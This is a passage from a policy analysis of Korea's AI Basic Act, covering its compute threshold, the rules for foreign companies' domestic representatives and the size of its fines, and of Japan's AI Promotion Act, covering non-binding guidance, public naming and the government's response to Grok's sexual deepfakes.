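A computation threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities may appear only in tests on the finished model. A start-up can also tell without a lawyer that it is far below 10^26. Computation also still matters a great deal for AI progress. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in the same statement in which he disclosed how little Anthropic had used.

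*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would use training compute to find models that might be dangerous, then test those models and assess their risks to decide what safeguards a developer needs. The paper also recommends updating thresholds as technology changes and combining them with other measures.

This is a good argument for a threshold, but Korea's is too high to work as a first filter. A first filter should let through some harmless models, because later checks can remove them. Korea's third criterion, that a model poses a broad and serious risk, is such a check. But officials apply it only to models trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, so they cannot use it to catch a risky model below that threshold.

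One solution is to lower the compute threshold and rely more on the risk criterion to decide which models are covered. The government set the threshold in its enforcement decree, so it could change it without a National Assembly vote. A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would include a model the size of GPT-4, and officials could still exempt one that posed little serious risk. However, the lower threshold might also cover Korean developers, which the government has been trying to help catch up with American companies.

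ITIF doubts that computation thresholds are worthwhile because it expects the reports they require to create administrative work without making companies more accountable. That could happen if the ministry only collects the reports, but it would be less of a problem if officials compared them with a developer's internal test results and asked about the differences.

### Attempts to change the rule

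When the ministry's study group on reforming the law first met on 25 March 2026, the ministry listed basing the safety duty on actual risk instead of total computation among the changes that would require amending the law. ZDNet Korea reported broad agreement that the threshold needed a redesign, since no Korean company met it in practice. The ministry's list also included a legal definition of a "deployer", a company that puts someone else's AI to use, which could help settle who owes which duty.

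In theory, a rule based on actual risk would fix the problem in Kaplan's figures, because it could cover a small model that is good at hacking. But someone has to measure the risk before anyone knows whether the duty applies. Developers testing their own models have a reason to interpret worrying results generously, while officials would need access to the model and people who can test it. Keeping a low computation threshold, and also covering models below it whose test results show enough risk, would avoid relying completely on either measure.

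The group has three divisions, for law and academia, industry, and civil society. BSA is a member, and in August it expected the group to review whether total computation was still a suitable measure. It also expected a decision on whether the duty applies to a model or to each product built on it. BSA prefers applying the duty to the model, since hundreds of products can share one. That approach makes sense for risks from training, but a company can add new risks when it connects a model to other software.

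Choi Woo-seok, the ministry official responsible for AI safety support, seems cautious about adding rules. Choi told a National Assembly forum in March that regulation needs careful design because it is hard to undo, according to ZDNet Korea. Choi also said the government should consider whether some new rules belong in existing laws, such as those on medicine or education.

Lawmakers have proposed changes of their own. 안 describes these bills from the summer of 2026, along with another that would add children and teenagers to the groups whose access and protection the law covers:

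| Main sponsor | Date | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | 25 June | Make companies limit in advance what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems |
| Lee Hoon-ki | 26 June | Confirm that companies may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Kim Woo-young | 8 July | Exempt simple AI editing, such as colour correction, from labelling |
| Chae Hyun-il | 21 July | Require public bodies to review security before they use AI |
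| Ahn Cheol-soo | 26 July | Divide labelling duties between AI developers and the companies that run services |
| Kim Sung-won | 3 August | Let the state designate and manage high-risk AI models |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Not reported | Treat AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact AI |

Kim Sung-won's bill would matter most to frontier developers. Kim, from the People Power Party, and nine other lawmakers argue that the current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for high-risk models. They overlook Article 32, but the mistake makes little practical difference while no model is known to qualify under it.

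Designation would let officials respond to a model's abilities even if its developer had used relatively little computation, so a developer could not avoid the duty just by training more efficiently. However, a company might not know whether the duty applied to it until the government had decided. Officials would also need evidence about a model before designating it, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. A workable law would need clear criteria and a power to demand test results before designation. In early August, all nine bills were still in the first stages of the legislative process.

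### The November framework

The presidential AI council's preference for amending existing laws comes from a framework it adopted on 6 November 2026. According to 김, under the framework the council also favours clarifying existing rules for companies over adding duties. It promises fast legislation if AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle.

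Reform of Article 32 could fit the first principle if the ministry presented it as a better definition of high-performance AI. But if the new definition covered additional models, the developers of those models would probably oppose it because it would impose a new duty on them. The promise of fast legislation might overcome their opposition, though perhaps only after a serious incident.

세계일보 (2026), a Korean newspaper, reports that the council wants separate legislation for defence and security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. That could affect Kim Sung-won's bill, which concerns models that threaten national security. Many of those models would be commercial products that the AI Basic Act already covers, so lawmakers could put the designation power in either law.

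The government has shown little interest in slowing developers. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in September that Korea was in no position to slow AI development and called for responsibility instead, according to Seoul Shinmun. The council also set up a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but its job is to find ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. Reports on the framework do not mention a decision on the computation threshold.

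### Amendments that have passed

Neither of the two amendments passed since the original law strengthens enforcement or changes Article 32. The National Assembly passed the first, which combined nine bills, at the end of December 2025. Money Today (2026) reports that this amendment reorganised the presidential AI council and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. The amendment also added support for people with limited access to AI. Some parts took effect with the main law in January 2026, and the rest in July.

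The government revised its enforcement decree to match. Officials who buy AI products for public bodies will be liable for resulting losses only if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The decree also made more groups, including job seekers and farmers, eligible for help with the cost of AI services. Every proposed decree change that Shin & Kim describes concerns access, purchasing, investment or research.

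Newspim reports that the Cabinet approved the second amendment, on sharing training data from government projects, on 13 October 2026 and that it takes effect in April 2027. A company that runs such a project may withhold data to protect trade secrets, personal information, copyright or national security.

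## Korea's reach over foreign developers and the size of the fine

Article 4 of the AI Basic Act extends the law to conduct abroad. A developer with no server or office in Korea can therefore fall under it, for example by selling subscriptions to Korean customers, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What does a domestic representative do?"). The ministry would struggle to check on a company with nobody in the country, so Article 36 requires the larger ones to appoint a domestic representative.

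### Which companies need a representative

A foreign AI company must appoint a representative if it meets any one of these thresholds, which the International Trade Administration also gives in dollars:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year

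A foreign company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order must appoint a domestic representative, whatever its size. The government clarified this rule in the final version of the enforcement decree, according to Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Other foreign companies must appoint a representative if they exceed certain thresholds. Officials convert foreign revenue at the previous year's average exchange rate, so a weaker won can push a company over a revenue threshold even if its sales have not grown.

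The 10 billion won threshold appears to include sales outside Korea, although Korea JoongAng Daily reported that it covers domestic sales only. In both 이's and Shin & Kim's accounts of the thresholds in Article 29 of the decree, the word "domestic" applies only to the number of users. The difference matters for small companies, but not for OpenAI and Google, which need a representative either way. An American start-up with 10 billion won in AI revenue worldwide and a few customers in Korea needs a representative under the decree, but would not need one under the newspaper's version.

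It is harder to say whether a developer with a Korean subsidiary counts as foreign. Article 36 covers companies without an address or place of business in Korea, and the International Trade Administration describes the rule as relevant to companies without a local entity. But a ministry official told ZDNet Korea in August 2026 that the answer depends on who actually runs the service. On this view, a company whose foreign headquarters runs the service needs a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary.

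The ministry's reading makes practical sense because staff at a local sales office may know nothing about how headquarters tests its models. But the reading fits the wording of Article 36 less well, and a developer could contest a fine on that ground.

### What the representative does

The decree's thresholds resemble those in Korea's privacy and telecoms laws, which have required foreign companies to appoint representatives for years. According to 이, the representative has three tasks under the AI Basic Act: submitting the safety results for high-performance AI, asking the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact, and supporting the company's safety measures for high-impact AI, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

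The representative can be a person or a company, and The Asia Business Daily reported that a law firm would qualify. The representative needs an address or office in Korea but does not have to be Korean. The ministry's help desk expects the representative to know enough Korean to deal with users and officials. The foreign company must give the ministry the representative's name and contact details and publish them on its website.

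If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, Article 36(3) treats the violation as the foreign company's own. The company therefore cannot avoid a penalty by blaming the representative for a late or inaccurate report.

이 argues that the representative does more than receive messages, since it has to check documents and deal with the government on the company's behalf. Before the law took effect, Seoul Shinmun reported that some in the Korean industry expected representatives only to pass messages to headquarters. For frontier developers, that prediction is closer to the truth at the moment, because all three tasks concern high-performance or high-impact AI, and few if any products are known to fall into either category. The representative of a company that sells a general chatbot may have almost nothing to file.

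Cooley and *Doing Business In* (Chambers and Partners, 2026) describe a broader role that includes answering government inquiries. A representative will probably do this in practice, but it is not among the three tasks the Act lists. A developer could therefore argue that Article 36(3) does not make it liable if its representative answers badly.

### Who has appointed one

According to ZDNet Korea, by 7 August 2026, more than six months after the law took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and reported the appointment to the ministry. Google had applied and was adding missing information. OpenAI had not completed its report.

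Companies in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the large developers had delayed naming a formal contact because they had been discussing the law with the ministry since before it took effect and saw little urgency. The companies said some developers may also have been waiting for the rules to change. In May, Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed requiring foreign companies to give their Korean subsidiary priority when choosing a representative, report any change of representative, and name a contact whom officials can always reach.

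In response, the ministry planned to meet the main foreign developers before the end of the year to ask about the delays and urge them to file. This approach is consistent with the grace period. However, an informal channel is most useful when the company and the ministry agree, and in a dispute the ministry would want a representative who had to keep replying.

Cho's proposal to put subsidiaries first follows a change to Korea's privacy law in October 2025. Before the change took effect, the privacy regulator found 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had Korean subsidiaries but had appointed a law firm or another separate company to represent them. It advised them to appoint their subsidiaries instead. A subsidiary gives a regulator more leverage because it has staff, assets and customers in the country, while a law firm can resign.

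Korea's competition regulator has moved faster on a similar rule. On 18 November 2026, it issued guidelines that require overseas platforms such as Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI to appoint representatives under the e-commerce law by 21 January, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026). The regulator offers a three-month grace period, but companies that fail to comply may face immediate investigations. OpenAI could therefore have a Korean representative for consumer disputes before it has one for AI safety.

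### The fines in a worked example

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of exactly 1 trillion won sells a video generator in Korea. It appoints no representative, does not label its videos, and ignores the ministry's order to add labels.

For the missing representative, the decree's schedule sets the fine at 20 million won, according to 이. For the ignored order, assume the ministry imposes the legal maximum of 30 million won:

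20 million won + 30 million won = 50 million won

The fines come to about $33,000, or 0.005 percent of the developer's annual revenue, an amount the company takes in every 26 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, so it would take in the same amount in three seconds. If the developer also failed to tell users that the product runs on generative AI, the ministry could add a fine of up to 30 million won.

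The ministry can probably fine a company more than once. The decree's schedule lists amounts for a first, a second, and a third or later violation, but the fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won every time. 이 points out that a first offence therefore gets no lower fine. A company that has already paid twice also faces no larger fine for a third violation.

It is less clear how often the ministry could fine a company for one continuing failure, because the schedule bases fines on the number of violations, not the number of days. Even if the ministry imposed both fines every month for a year, they would total 600 million won, or 0.06 percent of the example company's revenue.

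Whether the company saves money by refusing depends on what the ministry demands. Appointing a representative may cost no more than the fine, and labels are cheap for a developer that already adds them elsewhere, so most companies would comply with both rules. But a developer that earns 10 billion won a year in Korea, or about 27 million won a day, would lose more than the full 50 million won fine in two days if it obeyed an order to suspend its Korean service.

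The fine works best for orders that companies would probably obey anyway, because it does not rise with the cost of obeying. It gives a company little reason to delay a major release or remove a profitable feature. The ministry may also have trouble collecting it from a developer with no assets in Korea, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

### What a developer could lose besides the fine

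One reply is that large companies obey government orders even when they could easily afford the fine. Their lawyers advise them to comply, and their customers notice if they refuse. A Korean bank, for instance, might hesitate to build its services on a model whose developer was openly defying the science ministry. This argument is good for established companies that sell to businesses, but weaker for a company that offers a free app from abroad and has no Korean staff.

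Publicity can add to the pressure, but how much depends on the violation. Newspapers have reported that Google and OpenAI were late in appointing representatives, but few users are likely to cancel a subscription over such a delay. A report that a company had ignored an order about a dangerous product would do more damage.

The government may gain more influence through public contracts, where high-impact products with an impact assessment already have priority. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry proposed a system in May 2026 for confirming which AI products public bodies should consider first when buying. If confirmation depended on a company's record under the AI Basic Act, a developer that ignored an order could lose contracts worth far more than 30 million won. This would mostly affect companies that want government customers, and the government would have to be willing to do without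 their products.

Access to the Korean market is the strongest incentive for foreign developers to comply. Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's head of international business, called Korea one of the fastest-growing markets in the world at the opening of the company's Seoul office in June 2026, ZDNet Korea reported. A company that is hiring a local team for sales, engineering and policy has good reason to avoid a dispute with the government.

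The AI Basic Act does not let the ministry close the market to a company that refuses to cooperate. If the company ignores an order to suspend its service, the penalty is again only a fine. Blocking the service would require another law, or the help of app stores and internet providers. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reported doubts in January 2026 that Korea could easily regulate foreign AI such as Grok, the chatbot then at the centre of a scandal over deepfakes of children. The government answered that it already used older laws on illegal content and sexual violence against people who spread such images. Those laws do not make the developer change its model.

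Losing the best American models would hurt Korea too, so a threat to shut out a leading developer would be believable only in a serious case, or if Korean customers could easily switch to a competitor.

### The DeepSeek case

Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has shown that Korea can use access to its market to influence a foreign developer. In early 2025, it examined the app of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and recommended suspending it while the company fixed its handling of personal data. DeepSeek accepted, and new downloads in Korea stopped on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open.

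DeepSeek had appointed a Korean representative a few days earlier and acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. In April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including text they had typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they had stopped.

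At the time, the privacy law let the commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its total revenue. For the developer in the worked example, that would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the maximum fine for a single violation of the AI Basic Act. The threat of such a fine was believable because, according to Chambers and Partners, the commission had imposed substantial penalties on global companies in 2024.

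DeepSeek was probably less worried about the size of the fine than about losing new users in a country where its app had just become popular, while regulators elsewhere were asking similar questions. It gave the app away, so a fine of 3 percent of its revenue may not have been large. This supports the view that a regulator can change a foreign developer's behaviour without a fine.

The science ministry would find it harder to repeat this with AI safety. Without the company's help, investigators can read an app's privacy policy and watch where the app sends data, but they cannot get private safety tests. DeepSeek's changes were also fairly cheap, and Korean users who missed the app could use ChatGPT or a domestic chatbot. An order to hold back a leading American model would hurt both the developer and its Korean customers much more.

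### Objections from the American industry

American technology groups have mostly asked Korea to narrow the duties, because the fines are too small to be worth contesting. ITIF wants Article 36 changed so that revenue and user numbers no longer trigger extra oversight of foreign companies. It would base that oversight on risk, applying it only to high-impact AI, whether the provider is Korean or foreign.

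Revenue is a poor measure of risk, as ITIF argues. But officials can already find Korean companies at a local address, so requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative mainly exposes them to the same enforcement. The European Union also requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint representatives, as 이 notes. If Korea limited the rule to high-impact AI, the developer of a very capable general chatbot would no longer need a representative.

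The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another American trade group, argued that the draft decree could make companies label the same content twice, once as AI-generated and once as a deepfake (CCIA, 2025). It asked the ministry to accept a single clear label and to treat companies that follow equivalent foreign rules as complying with Korea's. The complaint about double labelling has merit, and Park attributes the overlap between the two provisions to a drafting error. The ministry's final guidelines partly eased the burden by allowing more flexible labels on content that stays inside a service.

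In 2025, BSA made a request that would matter more for safety, proposing that developers keep their safety documents and give them to the ministry only once officials begin investigating actual harm. This would protect confidential information and save work, but it would also end the only regular reports on frontier models that the law provides for, so officials would learn about a dangerous model only after it had hurt someone.

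Korean companies fear that the ministry will enforce the law strictly against them while foreign competitors avoid it. One industry source told Seoul Shinmun that foreign companies could easily try to evade Korean law. The source also worried that if Korea enforced the law strictly, other governments might respond to its sanctions by regulating Korean companies abroad.

Trade pressure has so far focused on other digital rules. In a joint fact sheet from November 2025, Korea and the United States committed to avoiding discrimination and unnecessary barriers against American companies in digital services. The fact sheet mentions network usage fees and platform regulation, but not the AI Basic Act. Its general wording could still cover an AI order that mainly affected American developers. An order to suspend an American company's main product could start a trade dispute, though a fine of 50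 million won would hardly justify one.

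## Japan's Article 16: inquiry, guidance and public naming

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, officials who are concerned about an AI product have to rely on Article 16, which is one sentence long. The Act has no counterpart to Korea's inspections, corrective orders or fines.

### What Article 16 allows

In the government's English translation, Article 16 gives the state these tasks:

- collect information on trends in AI development and use, in Japan and abroad
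- analyse cases in which someone developed or used AI for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method and infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures
- carry out other studies that help to promote AI

Based on the results of its inquiries, the state is to give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, and take "other necessary measures". Article 16 sets no deadline for replies, does not list documents a company must produce and gives officials no right to enter offices.

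In January 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote notes on the draft bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The office expected to collect information through, for example, surveys of public bodies and businesses. It also planned to investigate cases where someone misused AI to commit a crime, leak personal data or infringe copyright, and to consider a response.

The office's examples of a wrongful purpose include training a model on data about writing computer viruses so that people without expertise can make malware. An example of an inappropriate method is training on a website that the developer knows to be a pirate site, without preventing outputs that resemble existing works. If a chatbot often helps users break into computer networks, officials could argue that releasing it without adequate safeguards is also an inappropriate method, even if the developer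 has no criminal purpose.

The task of analysing cases covers only infringements that have already happened. If nobody has yet used the chatbot to break into a network, officials would have to rely on their broader tasks of following trends and carrying out studies, which probably allow them to send a letter asking about the company's tests. Article 16 therefore lets officials ask about a far wider range of AI than Korea's Article 40, but it does not require the company to answer.

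### The duty to cooperate

Article 7 defines the businesses officials are most likely to approach. It covers anyone who intends to develop or provide a product or service that uses AI, or to use AI in their business. This includes both a frontier developer and a bank that uses its chatbot. Because the definition includes companies that only intend to offer a product, officials can also ask about a model before its release.

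These businesses must cooperate with the government's measures. The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) writes in *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI legislation") that Article 7 is effectively the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies.

The Japanese text uses "must" for cooperation and "endeavour" only for the first half of the article, on efficiency and new industries. The Cabinet Office also called cooperation a duty in its drafting notes. The Future of Privacy Forum's weaker reading of this duty relied on a machine translation.

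Article 7's duty to cooperate is vague. It presumably covers inquiries under Article 16, since that article is in the chapter on the government's "basic measures". But Article 7 does not specify what a company must hand over, so even a flattering summary might count as cooperation.

Article 16 does not mention foreign companies, although nothing in its definition excludes them. The government's expert panel on AI rules had recommended considering a rule that clearly covered them, because officials might find it hard to get these companies' cooperation. In its interim report of February 2025, the panel suggested contacting foreign companies through a Japanese branch or representative, but the Act does not require them to have one.

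### The guidelines under Article 13

Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. One Asia Lawyers reports that the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025. The more detailed *AI Guidelines for Business* (AI事業者ガイドライン), which two ministries first issued in 2024, reached version 1.2 in March 2026.

The guidelines are not binding. The international norms the Cabinet Office had in mind were mainly those of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The office argued in its notes that these norms do not necessarily require binding rules, so voluntary guidelines were an acceptable way to follow them.

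Guidelines give officials a standard to cite when they act under Article 16. The panel wanted the guidelines to address how developers reduce inappropriate outputs, share information about risks and make their training data suitably transparent. Officials could cite a guideline on inappropriate outputs when advising the chatbot's developer to block requests for help with hacking, but a developer that ignored the advice would not have broken a binding rule.

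### Administrative guidance

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 governs administrative guidance, which it defines as guidance, recommendations or advice in which officials ask a specific person to do something, or not to do it, without imposing a legal obligation. A letter asking one developer for its test results fits this definition, but a warning to the general public does not.

Under Article 32 of that act, officials must keep in mind that guidance works only through the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and they must not treat the recipient unfavourably for declining to follow it. Article 35 requires them to make clear what they want, why they want it and who is responsible, and usually to put this in writing if the recipient asks.

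The chatbot's developer may therefore keep its test results private, and officials may not respond by, for example, holding up an unrelated permit.

Companies may still feel pressure to agree. In the public comments on the panel's draft that Japan's Cabinet Office published, one person pointed out that even a voluntary request from the government can be coercive in practice. A company that declined a request and later lost a subsidy would struggle to prove that the refusal led to the loss. This concern is greater for companies that regularly need something from a ministry.

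### The legal basis of public naming

The AI Promotion Act does not specifically provide for public naming. Its only express publication rule, in Article 18, covers the national AI plan. Any authority to name a company has to come from the words "provide information" and "other necessary measures" in Article 16, or from the government's general freedom to inform the public.

The claim that the Act allows naming businesses goes back at least to press reports from before the bill reached parliament. On 20 January 2025, Jiji Press (2025) reported in *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* ("AI bill to publish names of malicious businesses, without penalties") that government officials expected the bill to let the government investigate malicious cases that existing laws could not handle, advise the business and then publish its name.

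The Cabinet Office's notes from the same month contain a draft of Article 16 with the wording that parliament later passed, but they do not mention naming. They give examples of what the government might do after an investigation: issue warnings about cases that could infringe people's rights, create new policies to promote AI, and review existing rules. The list is open-ended, so it does not rule out naming. But if the office had intended Article 16 to create a new sanction, it would probably have told the bureau that checks bills.

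In February, the panel recommended that officials establish the facts after a serious problem, advise those involved and tell the public what they had learned. It did not specify whether officials should name the company. But it also wanted the government to help people recognise and choose safer AI companies by publishing information on the safety of widely used models, which would hardly be possible without naming companies.

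Parliament did not add a clause on public naming. Both houses attached resolutions to the bill, and Japan's Cabinet Office lists these resolutions alongside the Act. Such resolutions, like ministers' statements in debate, can show how politicians expect the government to use a law, but they cannot create a power that the law lacks.

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the system "name and shame," citing Japanese news reports, but says only that the government would probably have the authority for public naming. Chambers' account is also an interpretation.

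Other Japanese laws have naming clauses that the drafters of the AI law could have copied. Under Article 30 of the Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for instance, the labour minister may announce publicly that an employer broke certain rules and ignored a recommendation to comply.

The government does not always need such a clause. In 1996, the health ministry announced that radish sprouts from one farm might have caused a mass outbreak of food poisoning in the city of Sakai, and growers sued. The Tokyo High Court ruled in 2003 that the ministry had needed no specific legal basis, because it was informing the public and not imposing a sanction. The court still ordered the state to pay damages, because the ministry had presented inconclusive findings in a way that misled people.

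The Japanese government can probably name a company to warn people about a harmful AI product, if it has good evidence and presents it fairly. It has a much weaker case for naming a company just for declining advice, since publicity meant to punish a refusal looks like the unfavourable treatment that Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act forbids. Officials might argue that the company had breached its duty to cooperate under Article 7 of the AI Promotion Act, but that is a weak basis for a sanction because Article 7 does not specify what cooperation requires.

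Officials could combine a warning with an account of the refusal. A report on the chatbot might describe several break-ins and add that the developer had declined to share its tests. Officials could defend that disclosure as information, because readers need it to judge how complete the findings are. A list of companies that had declined to answer, with no evidence that their products were dangerous, would be much harder to defend.

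### Why the drafters left out penalties

The panel's interim report contains the main reasoning behind this design. One concern was that few people in Japan used AI. The panel cited these figures on generative AI from a 2024 government white paper:

| Country | Individuals who use it | Companies that use it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| United States | 46.3% | 84.7% |
| China | 56.3% | 84.4% |
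| Germany | 34.6% | 72.7% |
| United Kingdom | 39.8% | Not given |

The panel feared that strict rules would widen the gap. It wrote that Japanese companies generally have a reputation for taking legal compliance seriously, so they might respond to a new regulation by holding back more research and products than necessary.

But low use can also be an argument for regulation, because rules that people trusted might increase the use of AI. In a 17-country survey that the panel cited, 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77 percent thought AI needed regulation. The Cabinet Office accepted in its drafting notes that public anxiety was a major reason for the slow spread of AI.

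The panel also thought existing laws already covered many of the risks. Prosecutors can use the Penal Code against someone who makes a computer virus with generative AI, and such a case had already occurred. Transport and medical regulators have their own safety laws. The panel wanted the government to try these laws first, since the same AI can create different risks in a car and in a hospital.

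Existing law works better for misuse than for the design of a general model. The Penal Code can punish a user who writes a computer virus, but it does not usually require the chatbot's developer to make viruses harder to write. The panel found no existing law on the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. For harmful relationships between people and AI, it listed the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which the secretariat added after a public comment. That law organises public policy on suicide but does not set safety standards for chatbots.

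For risks that existing laws do not cover, the panel recommended regulating only where it could not expect companies to act voluntarily. It acknowledged that penalties make rules more effective, but thought they could slow development and would take time to define clearly. Officials could revise guidelines quickly. The panel also argued that a legal duty could influence companies even without a penalty, which helps explain Article 7.

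This approach is weak because it depends on officials knowing when voluntary action has failed. If the chatbot's developer ignores bad test results and keeps them private, it may appear to be managing the risk well. A voluntary inquiry would not reliably expose the problem, so the government might not learn that it needed a binding rule until someone was harmed.

The panel received 4,557 comments on its draft. Many individuals wanted regulation with penalties, citing deepfakes and the use of artists' work to train AI, while companies were more worried about what the government would ask them to disclose. Amazon wanted requests limited to the minimum that a specific risk required, and the accounting software company Yayoi wanted compulsory investigations only for serious threats to people's lives, safety or property. The Act gave companies most of what they wanted, although the November 2026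 outline would add orders and penalties.

### Whether reputation makes guidance effective

The Future of Privacy Forum argues that naming could be a powerful deterrent because Japanese business culture highly values reputation. This makes sense for a Japanese bank or retailer that earns most of its money at home and deals with the same officials every year, but some of the argument's assumptions are doubtful for a foreign frontier developer.

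Officials can only publicise a problem they know about. They can learn about deepfakes or a leak of personal data from victims and journalists, wherever the developer is based. But if the evidence is a private safety test, they may have nothing to publish except the company's refusal to share it. Naming a company for such a refusal has a weaker legal basis than other kinds of naming.

The government also has to be willing to name companies publicly. Foreign companies provide much of the generative AI that people use in Japan, as the panel noted, and the government wants people to use more of it. Accusing a leading developer could undermine that policy, and the radish sprout case shows that a careless accusation can be expensive. The threat of naming is therefore most credible when the harm is serious and the evidence is public.

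Compliance culture is a poor reason to expect a foreign developer to follow advice. The electronics industry association JEITA objected that the panel should not base its argument on the character of Japanese companies when so much generative AI comes from abroad. It added that many foreign companies have higher ethical standards than Japanese ones. But the panel's point was about obeying the law, and a company can take the law seriously and still decline non-binding advice.

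Japanese compliance culture could still affect a foreign developer through its business customers, who might suspend a service after an official warning. Individual users' reactions are harder to predict. The panel cited a survey of 4,000 people in which 66 percent wanted companies to protect customer data better, but people who say this may keep using a product they like.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, warned the panel that some foreign companies might weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and choose to operate in grey areas. SoftBank had an interest in making this argument because it wanted the same rules for Japanese and foreign companies, but companies have even more reason to operate in grey areas when there is no penalty. Delaying a new model worldwide could cost a developer far more than it earns in Japan.

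If the Japanese government published convincing evidence that a model was dangerous, customers and regulators in other countries would probably notice, and a developer that advertises its products as safe could lose business there. A notice saying only that the developer had declined an optional request would do much less damage to its reputation.

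## How Japan has used Article 16 so far

### The inquiry into sexual deepfakes

On 27 May 2025, the day before parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the lawmaker Toshiko Takeya asked whether it would help against AI-generated sexual images. Minoru Kiuchi, then the responsible minister, answered that the government would use Article 16 to investigate cases that existing law could not easily handle and to offer guidance and advice, according to 国会まるごとナビ, a website that collects parliamentary debates.

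Such a case arose seven months later, in late December, when the social network X added an "edit image" button to its chatbot Grok that let users alter any picture on the platform. Tokyo Weekender reported that some used it to undress people in photos without their consent. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in an incident database, puts the total at around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which some 23,000 probably showed minors.

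On 6 January 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara announced that the government would examine sexual deepfakes under the AI Promotion Act. Officials would analyse incidents and follow international trends, according to The Japan News' *Government to Investigate Sexual Deepfake Issue* (2026). The study would cover the problem as a whole, and Kihara left the details to the ministries.

The Cabinet Office also asked X directly to improve Grok's safeguards and reduce the output of sexually altered images, according to The Straits Times' *Musk’s Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*. The office also sent written questions about what X was doing to prevent images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their own likeness. Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) adds that officials wanted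 X to report its plan, and might issue guidance based on the AI Promotion Act if nothing improved.

That threat was weaker than it sounds because the request was already a form of administrative guidance, and formal guidance under Article 16 would have been more public but just as optional.

Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, disclosed the request on 16 January and said legal measures were possible if X did not improve. The AI Promotion Act contains no such measures, so she would have needed another existing law or a new one. The Cabinet Office was already trying to coordinate with the justice ministry, the police and the communications ministry.

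### Why xAI changed Grok

X first responded through its Japanese subsidiary, which said it would permanently freeze the accounts of users who made illegal content with Grok and would work with the police. X also said that it removed non-consensual nudity from the platform, but neither step changed what Grok would produce.

xAI, the company that develops Grok, did change the chatbot in January. It first limited image generation and editing, and put some features behind a paywall. On 14 January it blocked all users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then several other governments had acted:

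| Date (January 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Japan announces its study of sexual deepfakes |
| 12 | The British regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation of xAI |
| 14 | xAI blocks the editing of real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 | Japan discloses its request to X |

Pressure from other countries probably mattered more than Japan's request. The Ofcom investigation could end in fines or restrictions on X's service, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). California's attorney general urged xAI to act immediately, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), and xAI announced its block later that day. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok.

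Japan's request cannot be ruled out as a cause of the change to Grok. The reports of 16 January do not give the date of the request, and Japan is X's biggest overseas market. But Onoda said that day that X had not responded, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). If xAI had changed Grok to satisfy the Cabinet Office, X would have had an obvious reason to tell officials.

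xAI applied the change to all users, so people in Japan benefited regardless of what caused it. But the change was incomplete, and Onoda complained two days later that people could still create such images.

The Cabinet Office asked X for information about its safeguards but could not make it answer. American states can go further, because a civil lawsuit in the United States can force a company to hand over internal documents, such as those showing why it built a feature and what its staff knew about the risks. In November 2026, two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

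### Anime characters in Sora and Seedance

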